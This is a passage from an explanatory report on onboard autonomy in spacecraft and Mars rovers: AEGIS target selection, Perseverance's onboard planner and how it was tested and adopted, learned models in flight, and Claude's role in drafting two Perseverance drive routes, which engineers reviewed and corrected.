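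Sherwood and colleagues also report that the satellite's scientific return, measured as events captured per megabyte sent to Earth, rose more than 100-fold. This ratio can rise greatly without the satellite observing any more eruptions, because it can send far less data about each one. A full Hyperion dataset could exceed 500 MB, while the ten bands most useful for measuring an eruption, cropped to the hot area, came to about 20 KB, or 1/25,000 as much. The ratio would matter much more for a spacecraft at Jupiter with a slow link than for one in Earth orbit.

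### Picking rocks for a laser

A Mars rover often finishes its drive with hours of daylight left, but scientists cannot aim an instrument at a particular rock until pictures of the new location reach Earth. JPL wrote AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) to use those hours.

Engineers sent the AEGIS software to Opportunity in December 2009. Scientists had asked for large, dark rocks. On 4 March 2010, after driving to a young crater, the rover took a wide picture containing more than 50 rocks, and AEGIS selected one for a closer look with another camera. SatNews' *NASA Opportunity Knocks Finds Hard Rocks With Better Software* (2010) calls this the first time a spacecraft on Mars had chosen its own target.

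Curiosity had more to gain, because its ChemCam instrument fires a laser at rocks up to seven metres away and works out their composition from the glow. Each spot is less than a millimetre across. Before AEGIS, the team sometimes fired it "blind" after a drive to see what it would hit, according to JPL's *Laser-Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*. Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, explain how the software, which they helped develop, does better:

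1. The rover photographs the ground around it.
2. The software finds sharp edges in the picture and joins them into closed outlines, most of which should be rocks or patches of bedrock.
3. It measures properties of each outlined object, such as its brightness, shape and distance.
4. It discards objects that are too small or out of range, then ranks the rest by how closely they match values that the scientists have set.
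5. It rules out any target on or near the rover, which the laser could damage, and any that would point ChemCam's telescope too close to the Sun.
6. It aims at the best remaining target and fires.

AEGIS can also correct the aim when scientists choose the target themselves. Some of the mineral veins they want to measure are under 5 mm wide, and a 5 mm vein spans only about a tenth of a degree from three metres away. The software takes a close-up picture of the chosen vein and adjusts the pointing. Up to March 2018, it had improved the aim every time.

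As on EO-1, the team gave the software more authority in stages. They installed it on Curiosity in October 2015, and at first it only processed pictures and selected targets. They then let it point ChemCam, and finally fire the laser. Routine use began in May 2016.

### Better than a blind shot

*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (*Science Robotics*, 2017) provides the main evidence that AEGIS chooses well. Over 2.5 km of driving into new terrain, the software selected the kind of material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without it. Every observation produced usable chemical data.

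The team estimated the 24% for untargeted pointing rather than measuring it with a matching set of blind shots, but the gap is too wide for this to change the conclusion. More importantly, the 93% measures how well the software followed the scientists' preferences, which Amini and colleagues describe as a preference for outcrop. It does not show that those rocks taught the scientists more than others would have. The advantage lasted as the terrain changed. According to JPL, the software hit preferred targets more than 86% of the time over roughly its first four years of use, compared with less than 20% for blind pointing.

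Curiosity's ChemCam instrument averaged 255 laser shots per sol before the team introduced the AEGIS target-selection software and 311 afterward. JPL calls this a 25% increase, though the two figures give 22%. AEGIS had chosen 596 targets on Curiosity by 11 May 2026, and the team has found new uses for it. In April 2026, the rover's data arrived too late for a planning session, so the scientists did not know exactly where the rover was and could not choose rocks themselves. They scheduled two AEGIS observations instead (Schwenzer 2026, *Mars Curiosity Blog, Sols 4852-4858*).

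Perseverance first used AEGIS in May 2022, on its 442nd sol, when the software picked two rocks for SuperCam, the successor to ChemCam, according to JPL's *Perseverance's SuperCam Uses AEGIS for the First Time*. The rover uses AEGIS in the same gap after a drive. Roger Wiens, SuperCam's principal investigator, says in Space.com's *Pew pew! Perseverance rover on Mars picks its own prize rocks* that early results can alert the team to an unusual composition before the rover moves on. These early results matter more for Perseverance than for Curiosity because Perseverance drives much farther between stops.

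### Looking ahead from orbit

EO-1 analysed a picture after passing the site, so it could not photograph the site again until another orbit. In July 2025 JPL tested a faster method, Dynamic Targeting, on CogniSAT-6, a commercial satellite the size of a briefcase. The satellite tilted forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographed the ground about 500 km ahead. Onboard software found the clouds in the picture, and a planning program chose a clear area. The satellite then tilted back and photographed that area as it flew over.

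A satellite moving at 7.5 km per second covers 500 km in 67 seconds, and the whole cycle took between 60 and 90 seconds. EO-1's planner had needed tens of minutes. But the scientific judgement in this test was easy, since images of the ground are rarely useful when clouds block the view. JPL planned to try the method next on storms, and then on fires and eruptions, where the software would have to find rare events rather than avoid common clouds.

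### The price of a wrong choice

Managers had good reason to grant this authority more readily than control of a whole spacecraft. If AEGIS picks a dull rock, the mission loses a few minutes and a little energy, at a time of day when the team could not have aimed the laser anyway. The dangerous mistakes, such as firing at the rover, are few enough for engineers to list and block with fixed rules. Scientists also still selected most of ChemCam's targets when Curiosity began using the software, as Space.com reported in *Pew! Pew! Pew! Mars Rover Curiosity Can Now Fire Laser*.

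This explanation fits EO-1 less well. CASPER scheduled the satellite's turns and power, and a bad plan could have pointed an open instrument at the Sun, so the satellite needed four layers of checks. Managers were probably more willing to take the risk because EO-1 had met all its original goals by January 2002.

Sherwood and colleagues also worried about a "political" risk, that scientists would not trust the software enough to use it on later missions. They paid several scientists to help develop it, partly in the hope that they would recommend it to others. Spirit and Opportunity adopted software from the project to search their pictures for clouds and dust devils. Earlier cloud searches had taken pictures at fixed times, and only 10 to 25% of the pictures contained clouds. AEGIS has since spread to three rovers, an exception to Amini and colleagues' complaint that missions rarely reuse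 autonomy that has flown successfully.

### What nobody thought to look for

A more serious objection is that software with preset criteria finds more of what scientists already know they want. In 2007 Spirit's jammed wheel scraped up a patch of bright soil that turned out to be about 90% silica, strong evidence of past hot water or steam. Scientists had not been looking for this soil, and a program that ranked rocks by size and darkness would not have selected it.

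This objection is weaker for AEGIS because its measurements are mostly additional, and people still look at the pictures the next day and can choose another target before the rover leaves. AEGIS also selects rocks by appearance rather than composition, so the laser can still reveal something unexpected. JPL reports that AEGIS targets revealed unusual amounts of chlorine in one case and silica in another, and that these finds influenced the next day's plan. Selecting targets does lose one benefit of blind shots, which sampled some material nobody would have picked, but scientists can still request a more random sample.

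The objection is stronger when the software decides what to discard. EO-1 could delete a night picture in which it found no heat, and anything else the picture showed would be lost. Sending a summary instead would not preserve it, since the summary would contain only what the software was programmed to count. The software could also make mistakes, and in ground tests clouds or heavy smoke could make the flood detector fail.

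But people would have missed things without the software too. A heat-sensing camera on the Mars Odyssey orbiter was on almost all the time, but the limited link to Earth meant it collected only about 5% of the data it could have. Sherwood and colleagues proposed that software check the other 95% for dust storms, clouds and hot spots. Even a narrow search would be better than none, provided it did not displace the pictures scientists had chosen.

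Engineers have also tried to search for the unexpected directly, with software that flags whatever differs most from its surroundings. In one demonstration on EO-1, it flagged buildings in the Thai countryside. These were unusual for the area, but a scientist would still have had to decide whether they were interesting.

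## The onboard planner on Perseverance, 2016 to 2026

AEGIS and AutoNav worked within time slots that people on Earth had fixed. Until October 2023, NASA's Mars rovers followed a master sequence, a list of commands that set when a rover woke, heated its motors, drove, took pictures and went back to sleep. Planners could not know exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they added extra time for bad cases. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, cites a study of Curiosity which found that activities used on average 28% less time than planners had set aside.

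This caution also led planners to leave science activities out of their plans when they thought the rover lacked the resources for them. On Curiosity's 1,170th sol, for example, the predicted battery charge was so low that the team dropped a laboratory task and shortened some weather measurements (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*).

Perseverance had to collect rock samples as well as study rocks, so it needed to do more each sol than Curiosity. In 2016 JPL began developing software that would rearrange the rover's schedule during the day. The team calls this software the On Board Planner and the whole system, including the operators' tools on Earth, Simple Planner.

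### A drive that ends early

Suppose Perseverance has to drive, photograph its new surroundings and then fire its laser at a rock. Planners expect these activities to take 90, 20 and 45 minutes, and add margins of 30, 10 and 15 minutes. The drive takes only 75 minutes.

| | Fixed schedule | Onboard planner |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 10:00 to 11:15 | 10:00 to 11:15 |
| Idle | 45 minutes | none |
| Pictures | 12:00 to 12:20 | 11:15 to 11:35 |
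| Idle | 10 minutes | none |
| Laser | 12:30 to 13:15 | 11:35 to 12:20 |
| Idle | 15 minutes | none |
| Sleep | from 13:30 | from 12:20 |

The planner saves 70 minutes of waiting with the computer on if the instruments are warm enough and the operators allow activities to start earlier. The rover can sleep during that time to save energy, or make an extra observation.

The planner also helps if the drive runs long. Under the fixed schedule, each activity has its own margin, so a drive that needs 130 minutes runs out of time at noon, even though the other two activities have a combined 25 minutes to spare. The planner can let the drive continue until 12:10 and still finish the laser activity at 13:15.

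### One activity at a time

Operators send the rover a file of up to 100 activities. For each one they give a priority, a range of permitted start times, and estimates of its duration and energy use. They also list dependencies, such as pictures that must wait for a drive to finish, and set the minimum battery charge allowed at the end of the plan.

The planner builds a schedule in four steps:

1. It takes the most important activity that it has not yet placed, and begins with all the start times that the operators permit.
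2. It removes the times that would draw too much power at once, run the battery too low, or conflict with a dependency or an activity already in the schedule.
3. It puts the activity into one of the remaining times, along with any heating it needs. If no time remains, it leaves the activity out.
4. It moves on to the next activity, without looking ahead or changing what it has already placed.

This kind of algorithm is called greedy, and it can miss good schedules. For example, an important activity that could run at any hour may take the only hour open to a less important one. The planner then leaves out the less important activity, even though both would have fitted if the first had started later. Remote Agent's planner would have gone back and tried again, and the planner on EO-1 could have moved one of the activities. Perseverance's operators know the order in which the planner will place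 the activities, so they can often foresee such conflicts and change the priorities or permitted times.

The planner makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, and about once an hour while it is awake. It also reschedules when an activity fails, has to be stopped, or ends much earlier or later than expected.

A separate program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule and handles small changes. It runs about once a second. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller starts it early, so a drive that ends two minutes early need not trigger replanning. If a motor is still too cold, the controller waits. If the delay grows too long, it cancels that start and the planner makes a new schedule.

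Scheduling takes several seconds or more, so an activity's start time could pass before the planner finishes. The planner therefore schedules no new activities in the short period immediately ahead, called the commit window.

### Heat, charge and sleep

Perseverance has to warm many of its motors and instruments before using them. Gaines calls this "by far the most complicated part" of the planner's work. Heating takes longer early in the day, when Mars is colder, so the time an activity needs depends on when it starts. To limit computation, the planner divides the day into short blocks (10 minutes long, according to Parjan and Gaines) and treats the temperature within each as constant. Two activities that need the same part of the rover warm can share the heating if they run close together.

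The schedule still relies on predicted temperatures, but the controller checks the actual ones. If the rover is warmer than expected, heating can start later or end sooner, and if it is colder, the heaters stay on longer. Under the fixed schedule, heating had to last long enough for a cold day even on mild days.

The rover uses more power when awake than its plutonium generator supplies, so it takes naps to recharge. The planner starts from the battery's measured charge and calculates how each activity, nap and period of heating would change it.

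The planner controls the timing of nearly everything but has little direct control over the hardware. It starts command sequences that people have written, as the master sequence did, rather than driving the wheels or firing the laser itself. It cannot change the rover's communication sessions, and its requests to put the rover to sleep go through the same checks as requests from Earth. The rover's fault protection, which already guarded against operators' mistakes, also guards against the planner's. With these restrictions, a poor schedule will usually only waste time or lose an activity, but an error in managing heat or charge could still be serious if the other protections failed.

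### What the processor ruled out

Perseverance's planner shares a slow main processor with about 90 other tasks. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, put the processor's speed at about 133 million instructions a second and say a modern phone has 50 times as much computing power. Parjan and Gaines give 266 million instructions a second for the same 133 MHz processor.

The team wanted each scheduling run to take less than 30 seconds, which is why the planner does not backtrack. They also had to set the planner's priority on the rover's computer. With a low priority, other tasks would keep interrupting the planner, and a new schedule might come too late to use the time freed by an early finish. But the planner could hold up more critical work if its priority was too high. The team ranked it just high enough to interrupt AutoNav's calculations and limited how often it could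 run.

They worked out a formula for the amount of calculation in each run. Its fastest-growing term simplifies to:

(8 + 128(1 + p)³) × n³

Here n is the number of activities and p is the number of preheating periods. Doubling n multiplies this term by eight, even with no extra heating. The planner therefore considers only a limited group of activities at once and adds others from the operators' list as it completes earlier ones.

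An earlier version of the planner calculated heating times by root-finding, which approaches an answer through repeated guesses. The analysis also led engineers to replace this method with a table in which the planner can look up each value in a fixed time. They then showed that every part of the algorithm processes a limited amount of input, so every scheduling run must end.

The team rejected some improvements because they would have been too much work to verify. One was a program to predict how long each scheduling run would take, which would have let the planner shorten the commit window before a quick run and recover more idle time. Reich and Chien say the gain did not justify the extra code and testing, so the commit window has a fixed length. According to Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, the team also dropped an onboard check of whether the rover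 had room for an optional activity's data, because it would have gained too little.

In the planner's first year on Mars, a scheduling run took six seconds on average. The team may therefore have been able to use a somewhat more capable algorithm, but the average is a poor guide to the slowest runs, and a planner that backtracked would still have been harder to test.

### Two years late, with 500 sols of plans

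The team had hoped to start using the planner 90 days after landing. But they say they had little time for it before launch, because the whole ground system also had to be ready for an ordinary mission. Moffi and colleagues say the project paused from April 2020 to May 2022, although Reich and Chien say testing began in October 2021. When the rover landed in February 2021, its activities were still planned by the old method.

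Because of the delay, testers had about 500 sols of real plans, along with records of how long each activity had taken and how temperatures and battery charge had changed. They converted these plans into a form the planner could use and ran them in simulation. Some of the plans came from the fast drive to the river delta in spring 2022.

The planner has about 45,000 lines of code, roughly 5% of the rover's flight software. Engineers reviewed the code together and ran programs that search for errors without executing it. Other tools looked for memory errors as the code ran, and measured how much of it the tests had exercised. The team then used four test environments, each more realistic and slower to use than the one before:

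| Environment | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Quick trials while writing tests |
| Workstation test set | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests, at six to eight times normal speed |
| Mission system testbed | The flight software and computers | Tests of computing speed and of heating while the rover slept |
| Vehicle system testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Driving, taking pictures and using the arm under the planner's control |

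### Why rehearsing whole days was not enough

The teams behind EO-1 and IPEX, a small satellite that also carried EO-1's planner, had relied mainly on scenario tests. They simulated an expected period of operations, then repeated the simulation with different settings and disturbances. Reich and Chien judged this insufficient for Perseverance because the rover is more complicated than the satellites, its activities are harder to predict, and conditions on Mars vary more than those in orbit.

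Frequent rescheduling also makes the planner harder to test. Perseverance makes about 16 schedules a sol, and even if each could turn out in only two ways, a sol could unfold in 65,536 ways. Testers could run hundreds of realistic days and still miss a particular combination, such as a nap that begins halfway through a period of heating.

The team tested one ability at a time, under conditions that would strain it. They gave the planner false temperatures, made some activities fail, and let others run past their limits. In one test, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. The tester made A fail, and the planner correctly dropped C. Activity D, which had to wait until C had either finished or left the schedule, still ran. Operators use this arrangement for drives because it keeps the steps in order without letting one dropped step cancel all the later ones.

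These tests show that the planner's separate abilities work, but not that they work together in every combination. The converted plans tested some of those combinations. The team had also meant to run a formal Monte Carlo campaign, in which a computer varies the conditions at random over many simulations. They dropped it because they had real plans to use instead, though Reich and Chien say the campaign would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

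That was a reasonable exchange, but the two methods cover different cases. Plans from Mars contain realistic combinations that an engineer might not think of, but only from conditions the rover had already met. Random simulations can produce rarer combinations if engineers choose the right things to vary.

By February 2025 the team had completed 182 test cases and recorded 59 problems during testing, compared with six in flight. Parjan and Gaines report that several critical problems involved heating. Engineers fixed some problems in the software and gave operators rules for handling others.

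### Persuading the operators

JPL's managers had turned down onboard planners for Mars rovers before. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mission Systems Engineering*, say that engineers proposed both AEGIS and EO-1's planner for Spirit and Opportunity in 2007, and that the mission approved only AEGIS. Curiosity's team considered an onboard scheduler during mission design but did not adopt one. Hazelrig and colleagues give no reasons, but a scheduler would have controlled far more of the rover's day than AEGIS did.

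Perseverance's sampling goals strengthened the case for an onboard planner. An analysis before launch estimated that the planner would shorten the main mission by about 70 sols. But the rover could operate without it, and did so on fixed schedules for more than two and a half years. Moffi and colleagues give the mission's planned length as one and a half Martian years, or about 1,000 sols. The planner took over after more than 930 sols, too late to achieve most of the predicted saving.

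The team introduced the planner gradually. They tried it on the rover's twin in July and November 2022, then ran three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023. In August they held a final rehearsal on the twin, and operators began writing plans with flexible times while the rover still followed a master sequence. More than 150 staff completed seven training sessions before the planner took control on 5 October 2023.

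The first release mainly let the rover sleep when it finished early and save the energy for later sols. A second release, in 2024, let it use that energy the same sol for longer drives or for activities that operators had marked as optional. The team had planned a third release to help cut the planning day on Earth to five hours. Moffi and colleagues say that a simpler system was efficient enough, and the planning day averaged 6.5 hours by November 2024.

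Experienced operators had to get used to a planner that did not look for the best schedule. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, operators might expect the rover to choose a time that required less heating, and were surprised by how "dumb" the system was. Trainers taught them that nine times out of ten an activity would start at the earliest time they had allowed, even if a later start would use less energy.

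Flexibility also created new ways to lose an activity. If a heated activity had to start within a few minutes of a set time and the rover was colder than expected, the extra heating could delay the activity past its deadline. The planning tools on Earth now look for activities with less than 15 minutes of flexibility and add a helper activity that begins 20 minutes earlier, so that the rover is awake and warm in time. The helper activity uses some of the energy the planner was meant to save.

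After each sol, the rover sends back a summary of its schedules. Engineers can run the same code on Earth from the same starting conditions and follow each step the planner took to find out why it dropped an activity, even though nobody approved the decision beforehand.

### More than 700 sols in control

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the planner had been in control for more than 700 sols by December 2025. In that time the rover carried out more than 12,000 activities that scientists and engineers had requested, and drove more than 20 km. The planner revised its schedule an average of 16 times a sol. By early 2025, the number of revisions on a single sol had ranged from 5 to 55.

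The planner proved useful almost at once. Some staff had thought it too risky for collecting samples, but the team used it for a sampling attempt about a week after it took over. That attempt failed on sol 942, and another failed on sol 947. Each time, the planner shut the rover down early, while a fixed schedule would have kept it awake for work it could no longer do. Moffi and colleagues say this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge, so the rover could try again the next sol instead of spending it recharging.

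The planner also added nearly 800 metres of driving in about its first year, and up to 75 metres on a single drive. The extra distance was roughly 6% of the 13 km or so that the rover drove under the planner's control up to January 2025. On the way to its parking spot for late 2023, when the Sun blocked communication, the rover went 70 metres farther than predicted, which freed a sol for other work.

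The planner also improved some measurements. SHERLOC, an instrument that studies minerals and organic chemicals, works best within a narrow range of temperatures. Operators using fixed schedules often overheated it to make sure it was warm enough. The planner could start heating later and begin the measurement as soon as the instrument was ready. Once, the rover filmed the landscape for dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them. The better timing was luck, because the planner had moved the filming based only on spare time and energy.

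In the first weeks, the rover lost about 20% of the saved energy because the battery had reached its charge limit. The second release reduced this loss by letting the rover use energy before the battery reached that limit.

Gaines reports five flaws in the planner's software found in its first year, two of which contributed to the loss of an activity. In one case, the planner failed to schedule an activity. In the other, a new plan arrived by an unusual route through an orbiter, and the rover rejected the file. Ordinary plans from the first 500 sols would not have revealed that flaw, and a Monte Carlo campaign that varied temperatures and durations probably would not have either.

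None of these problems made the team go back to fixed schedules. They did go back for a software update, and from 8 November to 1 December 2023, when the Sun was between Earth and Mars. Although nobody could reach the rover then, there was little to gain from using the planner, because a parked rover has a predictable day and the planner had been in regular use for only five weeks.

### More than 10%, compared with what?

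On 28 October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* reported a paper's finding that the planner had raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%. The meaning of that figure depends heavily on the baseline, which the magazine's summary does not give.

Comparing sols before and after October 2023 would attribute to the planner the effects of every other change in that time, including new terrain, different scientific goals and a more experienced team. The gradual weakening of the rover's generator would also bias the comparison against the planner. A better baseline would be an estimate of what the rover would have done on the same sols under a fixed schedule. That estimate would depend on how much margin the schedule was assumed to contain, and a larger margin would make the planner look better.

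*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) gives the closest earlier figure, from an informal analysis of more than 300 sols. The rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the activities that operators had directly ordered. Some of these might have fitted into a fixed schedule anyway, so 7.7% may overstate the planner's effect. It may also understate the effect, because it leaves out the benefit that Chien considers more valuable, which is finishing a long series of tasks sooner by avoiding sols spent recharging. The figure also counts a brief picture and a long measurement as one activity each.

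A gain of about 10% is plausible given the waste on Curiosity. If activities there used 28% less than planners had set aside, a perfect schedule could have fitted in about 39% more (1 ÷ 0.72). No real schedule could recover all of that, because daylight, cold and communication sessions also limit the rover's day. The people planning Perseverance's sols still use a cautious model of its power, and Hazelrig and colleagues say that optional activities often run even when the model predicts too little energy for them.

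Most of the published evaluation comes from the JPL staff who built, tested or introduced the planner. Chien, who co-leads JPL's artificial intelligence group, called it "overwhelmingly successful" in 2025. Chien, Francis and Gaines wrote in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026) that the rover's idle time had fallen "significantly". Chien and Gaines had helped create the planner. They know it better than anyone else, and they have published its faults as well as its successes. Their counts of sols, drives and anomalies leave little room for interpretation, but an estimate of extra productivity leaves much more because it requires a comparison with a schedule the rover never ran.

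Outside researchers could make that estimate more convincing by stating the margins in advance and running the same plans through JPL's simulator under both methods. JPL's testers have done something similar with plans from the 2022 drive to the delta, comparing how far the rover would have gone with a fixed schedule and with the planner.

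## Learned models in flight and on the ground, 2003 to 2026

Chien and colleagues describe Perseverance's onboard planner as artificial intelligence (AI), a term that covers very different kinds of software. The planner builds its schedule by following a procedure that engineers wrote step by step, whereas a learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. Few learned models have flown in space, and NASA's Mars rovers drive and schedule their days almost entirely without them.

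### Rules, frozen models and models that keep learning

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) divides AI into rules that people write and patterns that software extracts from data. It also distinguishes offline learning, in which engineers train a model and freeze it before use, from online learning, in which the model keeps changing with the data it collects in operation.

| Kind of software | Where its behaviour comes from | Examples in flight |
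|---|---|---|
| Rules and search | Engineers write the rules or the search procedure | Fault protection, Remote Agent, CASPER, AutoNav, Perseverance's planner |
| Offline learning | Engineers train a model on Earth, then freeze it | Some picture classifiers on EO-1, cloud detection on the satellite Phi-sat-1, motion planning on the robot Astrobee |
| Online learning | The model keeps changing in flight | Small experiments on ESA's OPS-SAT |

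Online learning is the hardest kind to approve, because after some weeks in flight the model may no longer behave like the version that engineers tested. A spacecraft that corrects its position estimate is not learning in this sense, since its rule for making corrections stays the same.

Chiu, Wilson and colleagues say in *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) that planetary rovers still judge terrain mostly by its geometry. AutoNav and AEGIS both apply criteria set by people, so although Perseverance does most of its driving autonomously, this doesn't show how well learned models drive.

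The line between rule-based systems and learned models is not perfectly sharp. ECSS warns that the rules in a very large set can interact in such complicated ways that testing them poses much the same problems as testing a learned model. APL's engineers had a mild form of this problem when their spacecraft reached 200 fault rules.

### Sorting pictures in orbit

One of EO-1's trained classifiers sorted pixels into snow, ice, water, land and cloud. Scientists labelled pixels in earlier pictures, and a program on Earth found the boundaries that best separated the labelled groups. In orbit, the software only had to check which side of each boundary a new pixel fell on, a small enough computation for a 12 MHz processor.

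ESA's Phi-sat-1, launched in September 2020, used a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose numerical settings come from training. The network detected clouds in the satellite's pictures so that the satellite could avoid sending useless ones to Earth. The camera had not flown before, so engineers had no pictures from it to train the network on. They instead used pictures from another satellite, Sentinel-2, altered to resemble the new camera's.

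A mistake by either classifier would have done little harm, only losing a picture or triggering an unnecessary follow-up. On EO-1, a wrong classification would also have had to pass through CASPER and three other layers of checks before it could affect the satellite's controls.

### A first guess on the space station

Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 cm wide, flies inside the International Space Station on jets of cabin air. On 13 February 2025 it flew with a neural network that helped plan its movements. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone believe this was the first use of learned control on any free-flying robot in space (*Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, 2025).

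Their planner looks for the path that needs the least thrust without breaking limits on speed and force or coming too close to an obstacle. It starts from a guess, normally a straight line. It then replaces the real problem with a simpler one that is accurate near the current path, solves that, and repeats from the improved path. A better first guess should mean fewer repetitions.

The network supplied that guess. It took in 20 numbers: seven for the robot's starting position and orientation, seven for its goal, and six for an obstacle. It returned 76 numbers describing a complete path, four for each of 19 quantities such as speed and thrust. The team had trained it on about 13,000 simulated movements that the planner had already solved.

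Astrobee flew 18 trajectories around virtual obstacles in a four-hour session. For each movement, the team compared a straight-line starting guess with one from the network. The table gives the average number of steps the planner needed from each.

| Movement | Straight-line guess | Network's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Without turning | 2,096 | 2,357 |
| With turning | 634 | 254 |
| Around obstacles like those in training | 4,182 | 2,106 |
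| Around unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 | 3,065 |

The network cut the average planning time from 14.3 seconds to 7.0 when the obstacles were familiar. It did not help with unfamiliar obstacles, and in most of those cases its path ran through the obstacle. The network supplied only a starting point and the planner still enforced every limit, so the planner then repaired the path.

A poor first guess may still have made the result slightly worse. For unfamiliar obstacles, the average thrust cost was 0.65 with the network and 0.58 without it. For familiar ones, it was 0.39 with the network and 0.57 without it. These differences are not quite consistent with Banerjee and colleagues' statement that both starting points led to the same final path. There is often more than one acceptable way round an obstacle, so the first guess probably affected which one the planner found.

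The team suggests adding a check that detects unfamiliar situations and goes back to the straight line. In some parts of the station, Astrobee drifted even when its plan was good, because its camera found too few features to fix its position. The check would have done little to prevent this.

### Predicting where wheels will slip

AutoNav cannot recognise loose sand when its surface has an ordinary shape. Such sand trapped Opportunity and Spirit. Researchers have tried to solve this problem with models that judge terrain by its appearance. According to Chiu and colleagues, the SPOC and AI4MARS projects produced 326,000 labels for about 35,000 pictures from Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity. A model trained on labels like these can divide a new picture into areas of different terrain, such as sand and bedrock.

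But the label "sand" does not tell a planner how far the wheels will slip. Chiu and colleagues therefore used records of Perseverance's own driving, with 43,000 pictures from about 500 sols and 45 km. They projected the wheel tracks back onto pictures taken before the rover crossed that ground, and attached the slip it went on to measure:

slip = (gap between the positions given by wheel turns and by visual odometry) / (distance given by wheel turns)

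High slip was rare in these records, because people and AutoNav had kept the rover off doubtful ground. A model trained to predict slip directly could score well on average by predicting low slip everywhere. So the team first trained theirs to rank patches of ground from less to more slippery. They then had it estimate three values for each pixel: a middle value, q50, and a low and a high one, q10 and q90, between which the slip should fall 80% of the time. The hazard score is the larger of two numbers:

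hazard = max(q50, q90 − q10)

Suppose the middle estimate for a patch is only 0.1, but the range runs from 0.05 to 0.6. The score is then 0.55, and the rover treats the patch as dangerous because the model's estimate is uncertain.

The team tested the model on 35 sols kept out of training. It flagged about 70% of the hazardous pixels, and about 84% of the pixels it flagged were hazardous. Overall, it did better than the three earlier methods the team compared it with. A sand ripple covers many pixels, so a model that misses 30% of them will not necessarily miss the ripple, but these error rates are high enough that it could still make a serious mistake.

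The team then added the scores to a copy of ENav, the version of AutoNav on Perseverance. Paths over hazardous ground received a larger penalty, which changed the order in which ENav ranked its paths. The best-ranked paths still had to pass the usual clearance test, which rejected any that would tilt the rover too far or scrape its body, whatever the model's scores. But the test does not protect the rover if the model scores slippery sand as firm.

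Researchers tried the combination on a test rover with the same wheels and suspension design as Perseverance. The learned model ran on a separate computer because the rover's own was not powerful enough. The rover steered around several boulders, which showed that a model trained on driving records from Mars could work on Earth without further training. But the trial hardly tested what the model was supposed to add, because the ground was mostly flat and the obstacles were large rocks, which AutoNav can already detect.

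Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026) use no terrain training in *OWLS*. They give a vision-language model, which relates pictures to words, a written description of ground that a rover can cross. The model scores every pixel, and a conventional planner treats the scores as speed limits and looks for the fastest route. So far they have tested the method on a rover on Earth, on simulated Mars and Moon rovers, and on real pictures from other planets.

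### Two drives in December 2025

JPL used Claude, a vision-language model from Anthropic, to help plan two of Perseverance's drives on Mars. The model ran on Earth and plotted waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). These were the first Mars drives planned with generative AI, the kind that produces text or plans from what it has learned. Search-based software had been choosing short paths on Mars since Spirit and Opportunity.

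Planners normally set waypoints by hand, at most about 100 metres apart. For these drives, Claude used images from the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model joined ten-metre segments together, revised the result, and wrote the commands in the rover's own planning language.

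Perseverance's human drivers decided the first stretch of the second drive from pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead, according to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, the caption to a map of that drive. JPL's announcement therefore overstates the AI's role when it says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". Kuthunur overstates it further in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* (2026) by calling the drive "fully planned by artificial intelligence".

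Anthropic also reports that JPL's engineers made minor changes to the plan. They adjusted the route through a narrow corridor because images from the ground, which Claude had not processed, showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly. Anthropic sells Claude and has a commercial interest in overstating Claude's role, so its report of the corrections is more believable than its praise for the plan. JPL's statement that Claude used the same imagery as human planners can be true only of the images from orbit.

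The work on the 10 December drive divided roughly like this:

| Task | Who or what did it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the first stretch | Human drivers, from the rover's pictures | Earth |
| Draft the later waypoints | Claude, from orbital pictures and slope data | Earth |
| Review and correct the draft | JPL's engineers | Earth |
| Test the commands | JPL's simulation of the rover | Earth |
| Choose a path over the ground ahead | Perseverance's driving software | Mars |

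The simulation checked more than 500,000 variables. It could reveal commands that the flight software would reject and mapped hazards, but not rocks too small to appear in the orbital pictures. The rover's own software had to deal with those. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the software comparing possible paths from moment to moment. It could choose only paths inside the keep-in zones.

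JPL therefore delegated only a first draft, which people could correct or discard before sending anything to the rover. The rover took over no decisions from people on Earth. The likely benefit is saved staff time. Anthropic says the engineers expect the method to halve the time they spend on route planning, but JPL's announcement does not include that forecast.

Two drives are too few to estimate reliability, since a method that failed on half its drives would still succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. Engineers had also corrected the plans, so nobody knows how the original drafts would have performed. JPL could learn more by having Claude and human planners plot the same hundred routes separately, then counting how often reviewers had to correct each set. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NASA was still testing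 an AI tool for preparing the rover's routes.

### Why learned models are hard to verify

Engineers verify software against a specification, but for many learned models nobody can write a complete one. For example, no engineer could list every arrangement of light, colour and texture that loose sand may have in a picture, which is why they train a model to recognise it. ECSS names the lack of a complete specification as one of the main obstacles to approving such models.

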